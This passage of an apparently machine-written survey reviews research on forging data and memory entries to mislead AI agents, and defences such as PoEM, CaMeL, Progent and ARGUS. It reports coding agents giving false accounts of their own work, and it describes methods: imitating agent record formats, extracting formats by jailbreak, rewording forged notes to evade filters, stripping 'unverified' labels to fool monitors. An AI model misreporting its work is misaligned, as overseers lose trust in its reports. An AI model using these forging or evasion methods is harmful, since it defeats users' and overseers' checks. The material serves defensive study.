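| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The JSON rates are too close together to rank the models. The web page rates differ more. The bigger Claude and Gemini models did better than the smaller ones, but GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5-mini. Every web rate in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on as few as 15 attacks. With 15 attacks, a different outcome in just one would change the rate by almost seven percentage points.

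Web pages were easier to attack partly because browser agents don't escape any characters. A reviewer can type the same brackets that the condensed page uses, whereas every quotation mark in a JSON field is escaped with a backslash. To test how much this mattered, the researchers tried other characters on GPT-5.2.

In JSON, the choice of character hardly mattered. The attack succeeded in 41.8% of cases with the escaped quotation mark, 43.3% with a curly one and 38.8% with a dollar sign, which no JSON parser would accept as a quotation mark. Replacing the curly braces with parentheses gave 35.8%. On web pages, the choice mattered much more. The success rate fell from 100% with the real brackets to between 20% and 53.3% with substitutes.

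The structure of the planted text also mattered. Complete false records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of JSON cases across the six models, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose fields that didn't form a valid record. This fits the idea that the models recognise a record by its general shape. A complete record still looks like a record when dollar signs replace its quotation marks, but a few stray fields don't, even with better punctuation.

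These tests measure only whether a model misreads data. The 49.1% attack success rate against a GPT-5.2 agent comes from a second experiment, which gave the agent tools and a task. The researchers adapted AgentDojo, a public test suite with simulated office, Slack, banking and travel accounts, and added 108 attacks, about half of them in the office accounts. To succeed, an attack usually had to get the agent to act on the false data, so the misreading evidently carries over into actions. Choi and colleagues also ran these attacks against seven defences, and only the strictest form of data-flow tracking stopped all of them.

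### Knowing the format

To imitate a record, an attacker has to know what the agent's records look like. Choi and colleagues explicitly assume in their threat model that the attacker knows this. How realistic that assumption is depends on where the format is created.

Many formats are created on the user's computer, so an attacker can install the same product and study it. Nanobrowser's source code is public. The researchers worked out the page formats of Claude in Chrome and Antigravity by reverse engineering, or taking a finished program apart to see how it works. Coding agents display the output of GitHub's tools. The assumption is easy to meet for all of these.

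The markers around tool calls, which the pull request attack imitates, and the email format in ChatGPT and Claude are harder to obtain because the vendors' servers add them. The researchers got the models to reveal these formats with jailbreaks, which are conversations designed to make a model break its rules. This doesn't always work, but Choi told The Hacker News that a jailbreak over several turns had succeeded against GPT, Claude and Gemini with varying effort. A company's large and small models also tend to share a format, so an attacker can extract it from whichever is easiest to jailbreak. Choi expects this to remain possible as models improve, because language models can't reliably be prevented from revealing the formats.

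The tests with other characters make the assumption somewhat less demanding, at least for JSON, since an attacker who gets the punctuation wrong still has a good chance. The field names and general layout probably matter more. Once an attacker recovers a format, they can also use it against everyone with the same product until the vendor changes it.

The remaining conditions depend on the user, who has to give the agent a suitable task involving the page, issue or pull request that the attacker has prepared. With the coding agents, the user also has to approve the command. An attacker could improve the odds by choosing a popular product or a common error.

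### The vendors' responses

The researchers reported the attacks to the vendors before publishing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, while Nanobrowser hadn't replied when the paper appeared. Choi told The Hacker News in July that all three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, and that OpenAI and Google had asked for a copy of the paper. None had told the team about a released or planned fix. Nobody had publicly reported a real attack that used the technique.

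In *Agent Data Injection*, a short post on the website of Seoul National University's CompSec Lab, Choi reports that the review attack also works on later models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The post gives no success rate, but it is evidence that the weakness didn't end with the 2025 models in the table. The post was still up unchanged in October 2026, but this is only weak evidence that the attack still worked then, since researchers don't always update old posts.

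The security updates that coding agents received over the summer addressed other problems. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* lists patches for Claude Code, a new trust model for Gemini CLI when it runs without a user present, and tighter handling of a file where Codex keeps its working instructions. None of these changes affects how a model distinguishes one GitHub comment from another.

The most relevant change since July is that Claude in Chrome users no longer have to approve every action, as Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced in August 2026. By default, a classifier now checks each action against the user's request and blocks it if the two don't match. Users can switch this off and approve actions themselves.

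The announcement doesn't specify what information the classifier receives, so it's unclear whether it would stop the false "Read More" button. The real button's label would show that the click makes a purchase, which is grounds for blocking it when the user asked only for a summary. If the classifier receives only an identifier and the model's explanation, the click would appear to match the request.

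Anthropic also reports that, with all its safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. But in the announcement, Anthropic defines prompt injection as malicious instructions hidden in content and doesn't mention forged identifiers or senders. Resistance to planted instructions did little to protect Choi and colleagues' GPT-5.2 agent from planted facts, so Anthropic's figures don't show whether its browser agent would still click on the false button. Running the review attack on the current version with the classifier on would answer that question.

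## False records of completed checks in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes in a file or database, and these notes outlast a single context, unlike the code review that Choi and colleagues forged. A false note, such as a record of a safety check that the agent never ran, can mislead the agent in every later task where it retrieves the note.

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) introduced an attack of this kind called FARMA (Forged Amplifying Rationale Memory Attack). Earlier attacks on memory planted false facts or examples, but FARMA targets the agent's reasoning store, which holds its past decisions and the reasons for them. Agents consult this store to avoid repeating work, which is sensible as long as the entries are genuine.

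### From the planted entry to the skipped check

One of the agents in the study imports patient records into a clinical database. Before each import it has to check the patients' identifiers, the data types, whether the clinical values are plausible, and compliance with privacy law. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker gets permission to write to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin or a memory that several agents share.
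2. The attacker adds three entries in the format of the agent's own decision log. They state that another system has already validated the records from a particular source, so checking them again at import is unnecessary. The attacker labels the entries as written by the agent and verified.
3. The attacker adds ten more entries, each reporting that direct import is consistent with a growing number of earlier runs. The only earlier "runs" are the forged entries.
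4. Later, someone asks the agent to import a batch from that source. The harness searches the memory for entries relevant to the task and adds the closest matches, including forged ones, to the context.
5. The model concludes that the validation is complete and imports the batch without checking it.

The additional entries in the third step make the search more likely to find a forgery, and they make direct import look like an established practice. Defences that flag unusual entries also fail, because the forgeries are consistent with one another and soon outnumber the genuine entries.

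Karamchandani and colleagues ran each setting 50 times. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent performed the check with an empty memory and skipped it with the forged entries. The attack on the medical agent succeeded every time with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o mini, it also made a question-answering agent skip its lookups in 52% of trials and a shopping agent skip its product comparison in 48%. Those two agents could see search results or product listings when they decided, while the medical agent had nothing to weigh against its notes.

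The 100% figure probably overstates the risk to an agent that has been working for months. The researchers apparently added the forgeries to an otherwise empty memory, so no genuine entries about past validations competed with them. The agents also all worked in simulations.

### SENTINEL and the wording of an entry

The same paper proposes a defence, SENTINEL, which screens entries before the agent stores them. Its first four layers search for words such as "skip" and assess the entry's declared source. FARMA passes all four, because its entries avoid those words and name the agent as their source. The fifth layer, the Reasoning Guard, looks for five signs of forgery:

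- text in the style of the agent's own log that comes from an outside source
- a claim of more earlier runs than the memory contains
- many stock phrases about established practice
- a perfect record over an implausibly large number of runs
- an opening typical of the forged entries

Each sign gets a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and the guard adds them up with equal weights:

F = 0.2 (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

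It rejects the entry if F is above 0.5. An entry that shows only two of the signs scores at most 0.4, so an attacker doesn't have to avoid all five.

SENTINEL reduced the attack's success rate to 0% against the medical and shopping agents and 6% against the question-answering agent. It rejected none of 326 genuine entries. Removing the Reasoning Guard returned the success rate to 100%, while removing any other layer did not change it.

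However, the researchers took the guard's list of suspicious phrases from FARMA's own templates, so the experiment mostly tested the guard on text it was built to recognise. They report that the guard gave no significant protection in a preliminary test against an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased the entries.

### Proof-of-Execution Memory

In the August 2026 preprint *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim automated the paraphrasing. They gave a language model SENTINEL's list of signs and asked it to write notes that would avoid them and still convince the agent. After each attempt, the model received feedback on whether SENTINEL had caught the note or the agent had ignored it. For every agent model tested, the first batch of eight notes included one that worked. The successful notes were plain sentences saying that the agent had already processed a source, and a filter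 can't reject those without also rejecting many genuine notes.

Their defence, PoEM, ignores the wording of the memory and keeps a separate ledger of safety checks that the agent has run. Only the harness code that carries out actions can write to the ledger, and it adds an entry when a check runs. Entry i contains the action aᵢ, its subject xᵢ (such as a data source), the step number sᵢ, the previous entry's tag mᵢ₋₁, and a tag of its own:

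mᵢ = HMACₖ(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁)

HMAC is a common message authentication code, k is a secret key that only the harness holds, and ‖ means joining the values. The record is called tamper-evident because each tag depends on the one before, so someone without the key can't alter or insert an entry without breaking the chain.

When the model proposes to skip a check, the harness recomputes the chain and looks for an entry with the same check and subject. If it finds one, it allows the skip. Otherwise it runs the check, regardless of what is in the notes. Recomputing and searching a chain of 1,000 entries takes about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for a call to the model.

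Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that signatures and hash chains protect the entries in a log but can't reveal events that nobody recorded. Missing entries are a serious problem for a company trying to prove that its agent logged every action, but they do little harm in PoEM because they only make the agent repeat a check.

### Three models and three scenarios

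Rahman and Kim tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B in three scenarios modelled on FARMA's: importing a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. They ran 20 trials for each wording of the forgery, which gave 180 trials per model with obvious wordings and 300 with reworded ones.

Without a defence, the obvious forgeries always succeeded. SENTINEL stopped all of them, but it made almost no difference to the reworded forgeries, which succeeded in 98–100% of trials on the GPT-4o models and 44% on Llama. PoEM reduced both kinds to 0%. A second set of runs compared it with other defences:

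| Defence | Reworded attack, GPT-4o | Reworded attack, GPT-4o mini | Reworded attack, Llama 3.1 8B | Legitimate skips preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 44% | 99–100% |
| SENTINEL | 99% | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
| Rejecting unusual entries | 85% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Requiring signed entries | 99% | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
| Always running the check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

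Signatures failed because the attacker worked through a plugin that was allowed to write to the memory, so the forged entries had valid signatures.

The authors tested their own defence on models from 2024. The models' age matters little for PoEM's 0% result, because the harness overrides every unsupported skip, however readily the model accepts false records. The trials mainly confirm that the code does this. Age matters more for the authors' conclusion that the threat grows as models become more capable. They base this on the gap between Llama and the two GPT models, which is weak evidence, and they did not test whether a 2026 model would rely less on its notes.

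The table also shows that an agent can get the same protection without a ledger by always running the check. PoEM's advantage is that it avoids repeated work, which is valuable if the check is slow or requires a person's confirmation. An agent that can validate a file in a few milliseconds might as well repeat the check.

Rahman and Kim report that SENTINEL wrongly blocked 33–50% of legitimate operations, whereas its developers found no false alarms. The difference comes largely from the choice of genuine notes. Rahman and Kim wrote theirs in three styles, and SENTINEL rejected one of them, an audit log worded like a forgery, which accounts for the 33%. The 50% comes from a much smaller test using LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. These figures show that SENTINEL can't tell a formal genuine log from a forged one, but the rate in practice would depend on how often an agent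 writes formal logs. Rahman and Kim also used their own reproduction of SENTINEL.

### What an adaptive attacker could still do

Rahman and Kim tried three attacks on PoEM itself. They added a ledger entry without the key, relied on a genuine check of a different source, and planted a note claiming that the source was exempt from validation. PoEM blocked all three. A simpler version that tested only whether the check had ever run failed to block the first two.

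The authors acknowledge that PoEM protects only the decisions it covers, so an attacker could instead look for a harmful action that the harness doesn't guard. They also acknowledge that ledger entries never expire. An attacker could let the agent validate a clean batch and then change the data under the same source name, and the old entry would still allow the agent to skip the check. Anyone who obtained the key, or could make the harness run the real check at will, would defeat PoEM completely.

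Another apparent gap in the published design is that the ledger entry has no field for the result. If the harness records a validation that ran and failed, the entry would allow the check to be skipped later, just as an entry for a successful validation would. An implementation could fix this by recording only checks that passed.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a more detailed record, in which the harness signs a receipt for each tool call. The receipt covers the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes. A harness that required a receipt for a passed check on the same data could confirm that the check had passed and would detect swapped data. Basu used receipts for a different purpose, to catch agents misreporting their work. On his own benchmark of 1,800 scripted responses, half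 of them in languages other than English and Spanish, comparing the responses with the receipts caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened.

PoEM and Basu's receipts both depend on the harness recording events accurately. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They gave the coding agent Aider a hash chain and made its harness write 28 false records, half with a reply missing and half with an invented sentence. All 28 passed the chain's verification, since it shows only that nobody changed a record after the harness wrote it. A second ledger, kept outside the harness, logged the processes that ran and the traffic between the harness and the model, and it exposed every false record.

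In another of their experiments, an altered harness changed a software test's result from fail to pass before it reached the model or the record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. But the outside ledger also had the test's exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, which revealed the change in all 11 runs in which the test had failed.

FARMA's attacker can't change the harness, so an accurate internal ledger is enough to defend against that attack. External ledgers are also rare. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

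### False reports without an attacker

Agents also write false records of their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database's missing tables, but its new code discarded every command that would have created them. The user found out by restarting the server. Another agent continuing from that report would have started with a false record, even though nobody had forged it.

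A ledger like PoEM's would expose a false claim that a check ran, but it would not have exposed this error, because the agent had changed the code and was wrong only about the effect.

### How an unverified claim loses its label

A record can also become false as agents pass it along. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied this in pipelines where one model proposes an action, others summarise the proposal and store the summary, and a monitor (a model that approves or refuses actions) reads it. The original proposal may include a claim that the action is authorised and a note that nobody has verified this. If the summary keeps the claim but omits the note, the monitor receives an unverified claim as fact. Hu calls this verification-status laundering.

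To measure the effect, Hu wrote 40 requests that were acceptable only with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a company's data. Eleven monitors judged each request with four different notes. The table gives the approval rates for five of the monitors.

| Monitor | No claim of authorisation | Claim marked unverified | Claim with no marking | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
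| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the "unverified" marking from the note raised Llama's approval rate from 5% to 60% and Qwen's from 9% to 98%. Both then treated the unmarked claim almost exactly like a verified one. Most of the monitors are small, older models, but DeepSeek V4 Flash is from 2026 and shows the largest change. Mistral approved everything even when the note said the claim was unverified, so its approval rate could not rise.

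The unmarked note also left out the attribution to the planning agent, so the missing label may not explain the whole change. In a separate test on Qwen2.5 14B, the approval rate was 87% when the note recorded the authorisation only as reported by the requester, and 16% when the note included the word "unverified". For that model, at least, the explicit label accounted for most of the difference in approvals.

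Ordinary summarising and storage removed the label even without an attacker. Summarisers lost its meaning in 10–13% of the notes Hu examined, while models compressing notes for memory lost it in 36–90%, depending on the model. In the full pipeline, three monitors approved 57–81% of the risky requests, compared with 0–5% when they received the original label.

Even when the label survived, it made the same three monitors more cautious about everything without helping them tell risky requests from safe ones. With the label in place, they refused between 47% and 100% of harmless requests, such as adding a new employee to a shared calendar. After the pipeline had processed the notes, they refused none of them.

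Hu tried several repairs:

- A better summariser kept the words about verification in 98% of cases, up from 59%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of risky requests. The summaries often stated the authorisation as the main point and left the caveat to the end.
- Adding the label back at the end of notes that had lost it reduced approval by 15 to 27 percentage points, which left it far above the original level.
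- Telling monitors to accept only verified authorisation removed the effect in two Qwen models. It made the effect larger in a third, and Llama began refusing many legitimate requests whose authorisation was verified.

Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, which the monitor would read directly. He didn't build such a system, but he tested whether a structured field survives a summary. Qwen2.5 7B preserved the status in 85–88% of cases when it was a JSON field and 20–25% when it was ordinary prose, while Llama 3.1 8B preserved it in 10% of cases as JSON and in all cases as prose. A structured field is therefore not reliably safer than a sentence if a model can rewrite it, so ordinary software would have to copy the status separately instead of passing it through the summariser.

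## Separating trusted from untrusted data inside the agent

PoEM's ledger protects only facts about whether the agent has run a check. Agents depend on many other facts, including who sent an email, which account a supplier uses and which button an identifier belongs to. To protect these, the harness has to keep trusted data separate from text that outsiders can write, from the moment a tool returns them until the agent acts.

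Choi and colleagues measured how well existing defences do this by adding each one to the GPT-5.2 agent they had attacked in AgentDojo. They used the same 108 attacks with forged data and 935 with planted instructions, along with 96 harmless user tasks. They judged each outcome from the agent's tool calls, final answer and any changes to the simulated accounts.

| Defence | How it works | Data attacks that succeeded |
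|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's training | 53 (49.1%) |
| Input filter | Scans incoming text for planted instructions | 54 (50.0%) |
| Output check | Compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 49 (45.4%) |
| Plan-then-execute | Fixes the plan before the agent reads outside data | 44 (40.7%) |
| Nonces | Add a random value to each field name | 31 (28.7%) |
| CaMeL without policies | Keeps outside data away from the model that chooses the actions | 27 (25.0%) |
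| CaMeL, normal tracking | Also labels data by origin and restricts its use | 25 (23.1%) |
| Progent | Enforces written rules on tool calls | 24 (22.2%) |
| CaMeL, strict tracking | Also tracks data that only influences a decision | 0 (0%) |

Instruction attacks succeeded in 0.2% of attempts with no added defence, and in at most 0.7% with any of the defences. Because the model already resisted nearly all of these attacks, a test that used only them would show little difference between a good defence and a useless one.

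### The boundary that training covers

When developers train models to resist planted instructions, they mark instructions by role, by a fixed position in a template or with special tokens. None of these marks separates an email's sender from its body, which would explain why the training did so little against data attacks.

Choi and colleagues suggest extending the training to cover trusted and untrusted data. That would probably be harder, because whether a field is trustworthy depends on the tool. A mail service sets the sender field, but anyone filling in a web form can type any name.

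A model may also make little use of accurate information about a source. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, gave several families of open-weight models 450 tasks that required choosing an agent's next action. The researchers changed only whether a statement's source had the authority to determine the decision, keeping the task, the statement, its position and the policy the same. The models chose a different action in 5.4% of what the paper calls competing cases and 1.7% of what it calls supporting cases.

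This is an audit of models, not a defence, and it varies true source information instead of forging it. The low percentages are also ambiguous, because a model that ignores a statement whatever its source would score the same as one that believes it whatever its source. Still, the results give little reason to expect a better label to change what a model does, unless something outside the model enforces the label.

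### Filters and fixed plans

The input filter was Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which had also missed AIOpsDoom's false explanations. It flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks but none of the 108 data attacks. Like AIOpsDoom's explanations, a forged email record contains no attempt to redirect the model. One more data attack succeeded with the filter than without it, probably by chance.

The output check, AlignmentCheck, uses a model to judge whether the agent's actions match the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the forged data as the problem in only one of those 14, and gave unrelated reasons for the other 13 that could have misled the reviewer. The check fails because the agent is still doing the user's task. For example, a payment to the wrong account still matches a request to make a payment.

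In the plan-then-execute design, called IsolateGPT, a planner writes a list of actions from the user's request, and a separate executor carries them out. Planted text can't add a step to the list, but it can supply the values that the steps use. For example, a false account number in an invoice doesn't change a plan to read the invoice and pay the account it names. Choi and colleagues suspect that the design's small improvement came about because the executor's narrow job made it focus more on the structure of tool results. Writing exact values into the plan would prevent more attacks, but the agent could then no longer use anything it learned while carrying out the plan.

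### Nonces and missing punctuation

ChatGPT Atlas uses nonces to protect buttons, and the same method can protect the fields of a record. The harness might add six random characters to the end of the field name "sender" and tell the model to trust only fields with that ending. The sender field in a forged record would then have the wrong name.

In tests on models without an agent, this reduced the success rate of JSON attacks from 31.3–43.3% to at most 3.0%. On web pages, attacks with a missing or wrong nonce never succeeded. In the agent tests, however, 28.7% of attacks succeeded.

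Most of these added a false item to a list. Suppose a user asks for the total of this month's bank transactions, and one transaction's description contains text that looks like another transaction. To answer a question about one particular field, the model has to find that field by name, and the forged one doesn't match. But to add up the list, the model goes through everything that looks like a transaction and includes the false one, even though its field names lack the nonce. A parser would find only the real transactions, so a harness could avoid this mistake by having ordinary code do the counting and adding.

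Nonces slightly reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed, from 86.5% to 83.3%. The longer field names also made some models less accurate. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on harmless JSON questions fell from 81.2% to 74.1%, while that of the OpenAI and Gemini models barely changed. Nonces must be attached to a field name or identifier, but GitHub's command-line tool can return comments as plain text, which has neither.

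Another defence is to strip delimiters from outsiders' text. Because language models also treat substitutes such as dollar signs as delimiters, Choi and colleagues had to strip a wide range of characters. In their tests on models, this reduced the success rate of JSON attacks to at most 3.0%, but web attacks still succeeded up to 26.7% of the time.

It also damaged legitimate data. An agent can't open a link or a file if some of the punctuation is missing from its web address or path. Accuracy on harmless JSON questions fell from at least 81.2% to between 67.9% and 72.3%. On web pages it fell from at least 97.8% to between 67.2% and 80.6%.

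### Rules on tool calls

Progent enforces written rules for each tool, such as a list of accounts that may receive payments. The harness applies the rules outside the model, so a deceived model can't override them. Data attacks succeeded 22.2% of the time, always by forging a value that no rule restricted. The agent still completed 81.4% of harmless tasks.

Qu and colleagues point out that Progent doesn't track where data came from and that its guarantees extend only as far as its policy. *Agent-Sentry* gives an example of the problem. In one simulated office, the user wants to email a colleague called Lily in some tasks, while in others an attacker wants the agent to send her a message. If the rules allow Lily's address, the attack works, and if they forbid it, the legitimate tasks fail.

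The same paper found that Progent's results varied with the tasks. On the original AgentDojo tasks and those of AgentDyn, a similar test suite, Progent let 93.7% of harmless runs through and blocked 88.4% of attacks. On a larger set the researchers created, it blocked 97.7% of attacks but let only 69.2% of harmless runs through. The researchers were comparing Progent with their own system, and these results depend on how well they wrote Progent's rules.

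### An account number from an email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program, but never receives outside data. The quarantined model reads outside data and extracts values for the program, but can't use tools. Planted text therefore can't change which tools the program calls. It can still make the quarantined model extract a false value. When CaMeL had no policies, 25.0% of data attacks succeeded this way.

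Data-flow tracking is meant to catch that false value. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that Alice, a plumber, emailed. Mallory has sent an email whose body imitates a second email from Alice and gives Mallory's account number.

1. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the emails, extracts the account number and amount from Alice's invoice, and makes the payment.
2. The mail tool returns the emails. The harness labels each sender field as set by the mail service and each body as text from an outsider.
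3. The quarantined model mistakes the forged email for Alice's and extracts Mallory's account number.
4. The harness labels this number "from email body", because that is where the model found it. The model can't change the label.
5. The program calls the payment tool. A rule for this tool requires the payee's account number to come from the user or the bank's list of saved payees. The label doesn't meet this requirement, so the harness blocks the payment.

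The protection doesn't require anyone to notice the forgery. The model was completely deceived, and the payment still failed.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give a general rule for passing on labels. Each value x has an integrity level I(x), which is higher for more trusted sources. If the levels form a single scale, a result computed from values x₁ to xₙ has the level

I(result) = min(I(c), I(x₁), …, I(xₙ)),

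where c stands for the conditions that determined whether the step would run. A tool runs only if its input reaches the level that its policy requires. If the user's words have level 1 and an email body has level 0, the account number gets min(1, 0) = 0. The payment tool requires 1, so the call fails. Summarising or rephrasing the email can't raise the level.

The term I(c) covers implicit flows, in which outside data only influences a decision. For example, a program might pay a saved account if an email reports that the work is finished. The account number is trusted, but the stranger who wrote the email decides whether the payment happens. CaMeL tracks implicit flows in its strict mode but not in its normal mode.

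The normal mode's result of 23.1% doesn't show how well normal tracking would work if the code were correct. Choi and colleagues found a bug in the published code that removed the label when the quarantined model extracted a value, which is the fourth step in the example. They reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

### Keeping labels accurate

Labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted help only if attackers can't write them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which recorded agent runs were replayed through a monitor, and a single planted line with false provenance defeated a simple check on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to a call the harness had made fixed this. The harness should therefore attach the label itself when a tool returns, without relying on any description of the source in the result.

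Hu's experiments showed how a summary can lose the warning that a claim is unverified. A cautious harness can instead trust too little. If it gives a summary of 50 messages the lowest trust label of any of them, a single comment from a stranger makes the whole summary untrusted, and the harness may then block legitimate actions. The same paper recommends summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately or tracking the source of each claim.

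### The cost of strict tracking

With strict CaMeL, the agent completed 35 of the suite's 96 harmless tasks (36.5%), compared with 83 (86.5%) without it. The rule that blocked Mallory's account number would also block the correct number in Alice's real invoice, because both come from the body of an email. People often want an agent to act on what someone else has written.

*Agent-Sentry* reports a similar result from its own comparison, in which CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but preserved only 31.0% of harmless runs. CaMeL also took an average of 26.6 seconds per run, while Progent took 4.3.

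Qu and colleagues point out that even at this cost, CaMeL doesn't protect the model's judgement. If a paper praises itself and sways the agent, the agent can write a favourable review without making a forbidden tool call. Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to also flag unsafe data in the final answer, which catches some false reports. This extension may also have contributed to the low completion rate, since an agent can't answer a question about an email without using the email.

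### Labels that last between requests

Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents that remember results from earlier requests. They assume an attacker who can plant text in outside sources, return false but correctly formatted data, and control some of the agent's tools. They treat the user's request and the security policy as trusted.

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. SPA stores the number with a label marking it as untrusted, and the label is still attached on Tuesday. The model that plans Tuesday's payment receives only a description of the stored data. It must write the complete plan before any tool runs, and the harness checks every label in the plan before carrying it out.

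Girrens and Wang tested this design only on planted instructions, using GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. Without label checks, only 0.4% of 949 attacks succeeded, because the planner never received the planted text. The checks reduced this to zero but also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. In tests that spread each task over several requests, they lowered attack success from 0.3% to 0.2% and completion from 62.5% to 35.3%.

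The label checks had almost nothing to stop in these attacks, so the results mostly measure the checks' drawbacks. A test with forged account numbers would be much more informative, since those can pass through a correct plan. SPA's rule should block them for the same reason strict CaMeL does. SPA mainly adds protection for stored data, since it doesn't clearly improve the trade-off between security and usefulness.

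### Exceptions for particular fields

An agent could do more if the harness let some outside data through for specific purposes. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes CXI, a system that does this for each field of a tool call. In its threat model, the attacker can write to logs, tool results, stored memories and messages from other agents, but can't change the user's goal, the policy or the software that enforces it.

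Suppose a coding agent reads a build log to find out which file caused an error. The log has to supply the file's path, but it has no business choosing the tool or marking the repair as approved. CXI uses the rule

W ↛ X unless W → D → X,

where W is text that an attacker could have written, X is a protected field and D is a typed release. A typed release is a value that trusted code has checked and approved for one particular field. The code might check that the path leads to a file inside the project, and then allow it in the path field and nowhere else.

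Before the tool runs, the harness must also have authorised the exact effect of any content such as a code change or a database command. The call also needs a permission that the harness uses up when the tool runs, so a planted log entry can't make the agent repeat an approved action.

In 400 coding runs, the agent safely completed 231 tasks, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call. The headline results don't separate forged data from planted instructions. They also don't include a completion rate without CXI, which would show how much useful work the checks prevented.

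A typed release checks only that a value is suitable for a field, so the value may still be wrong. If a forged log entry attributes a fault to a healthy file in the same project, the file's path still passes the check. For Alice's invoice, the trusted code could compare the account number with the saved payees. This would stop Mallory, but it would also stop the first payment to any new supplier unless the user confirmed it.

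### Judging whether the evidence supports an action

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is more flexible and allows an action if legitimate evidence supports it. It is designed for requests such as "pay my latest electricity bill", which an agent can't carry out without reading the bill. It treats the user's request and the agent's standing instructions as trusted. The attacker can plant text in tool results, tool descriptions, retrieved documents, memories, installed skills and messages from other agents.

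In their main example, the bill contains a hidden note requesting a second transfer as a service charge. A defence that checks only which tool the agent uses would allow this, because the real payment uses the same one. ARGUS handles it as follows:

1. It keeps a graph of which texts led to which actions, starting with the user's request.
2. When the agent reads the bill, ARGUS divides it into passages and labels each one as benign or anomalous, depending on whether earlier benign evidence supports it.
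3. When the agent proposes a payment, ARGUS traces the amount and account number back to the passages they came from.
4. If any part depends on an anomalous passage, ARGUS treats the action as risky. It then checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the payment and whether the payment stays within the user's request.
5. It blocks the action if either check fails and gives the agent a hint for a safer attempt.

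The researchers wrote 320 attacks to fit 40 tasks. ARGUS reduced the attacks' success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, and the agent completed 87.5% of tasks when there was no attack. The agent used 24% more tokens with ARGUS than without it.

Of the 2026 defences, ARGUS was tested on the attacks most relevant to forged signals. Besides planted instructions, these included invented conditions, false evidence and attacker-chosen values for a tool call. But none of the eight attack categories consists of forging a sender or a tool result, so the 3.8% can't be compared with the results for CaMeL or Progent. ARGUS also has to recognise a passage as anomalous, and a false account number in the usual position on the bill may not look as out of place as a service charge in a hidden note.

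### Learning from an agent's earlier runs

Agent-Sentry learns what an agent normally does instead of using hand-written rules. It trusts the user and the harness, and assumes that attackers plant text in the sources the agent reads. It is designed to stop unauthorised actions, so a false summary that leads to no tool call is outside its scope.

For each tool call, the agent's model lists the source of every value. A classifier compares the pattern of sources with earlier runs and allows the call, blocks it or marks it as uncertain. An uncertain call goes ahead if its sensitive values are on a list from earlier harmless runs and come from trusted sources. Otherwise, another language model compares the call with the user's request. In the tests with a trained classifier, only 3.1% of decisions reached this last model, which kept the average delay low.

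*Agent-Sentry* reports in its abstract that the system blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. These figures come from a rule-based version tested on the same runs it was fitted to. On runs it had not been fitted to, that version blocked 93.2% and allowed 87.1%, while the trained classifier blocked 91.2% and allowed 69.1%. On the researchers' larger set of runs, the classifier blocked 96.8% and allowed 96.4%, so it seems to need many examples from the agent it protects.

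All of these tests used planted instructions, and the block rate stayed between 90.8% and 92.3% across three wordings. Forged data would be harder to stop, partly because the system relies on the agent's model to report where values came from. Software checks catch some false reports, for instance when a value isn't in the source the model named.

The last model is another weak point. It is meant to detect orders or claims of authority in text that should only describe something, such as a line at the end of a bill telling the agent to use a different account. The researchers acknowledge that this won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks real but has the attacker's account number instead of the supplier's.

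## Authenticating the sender of an event

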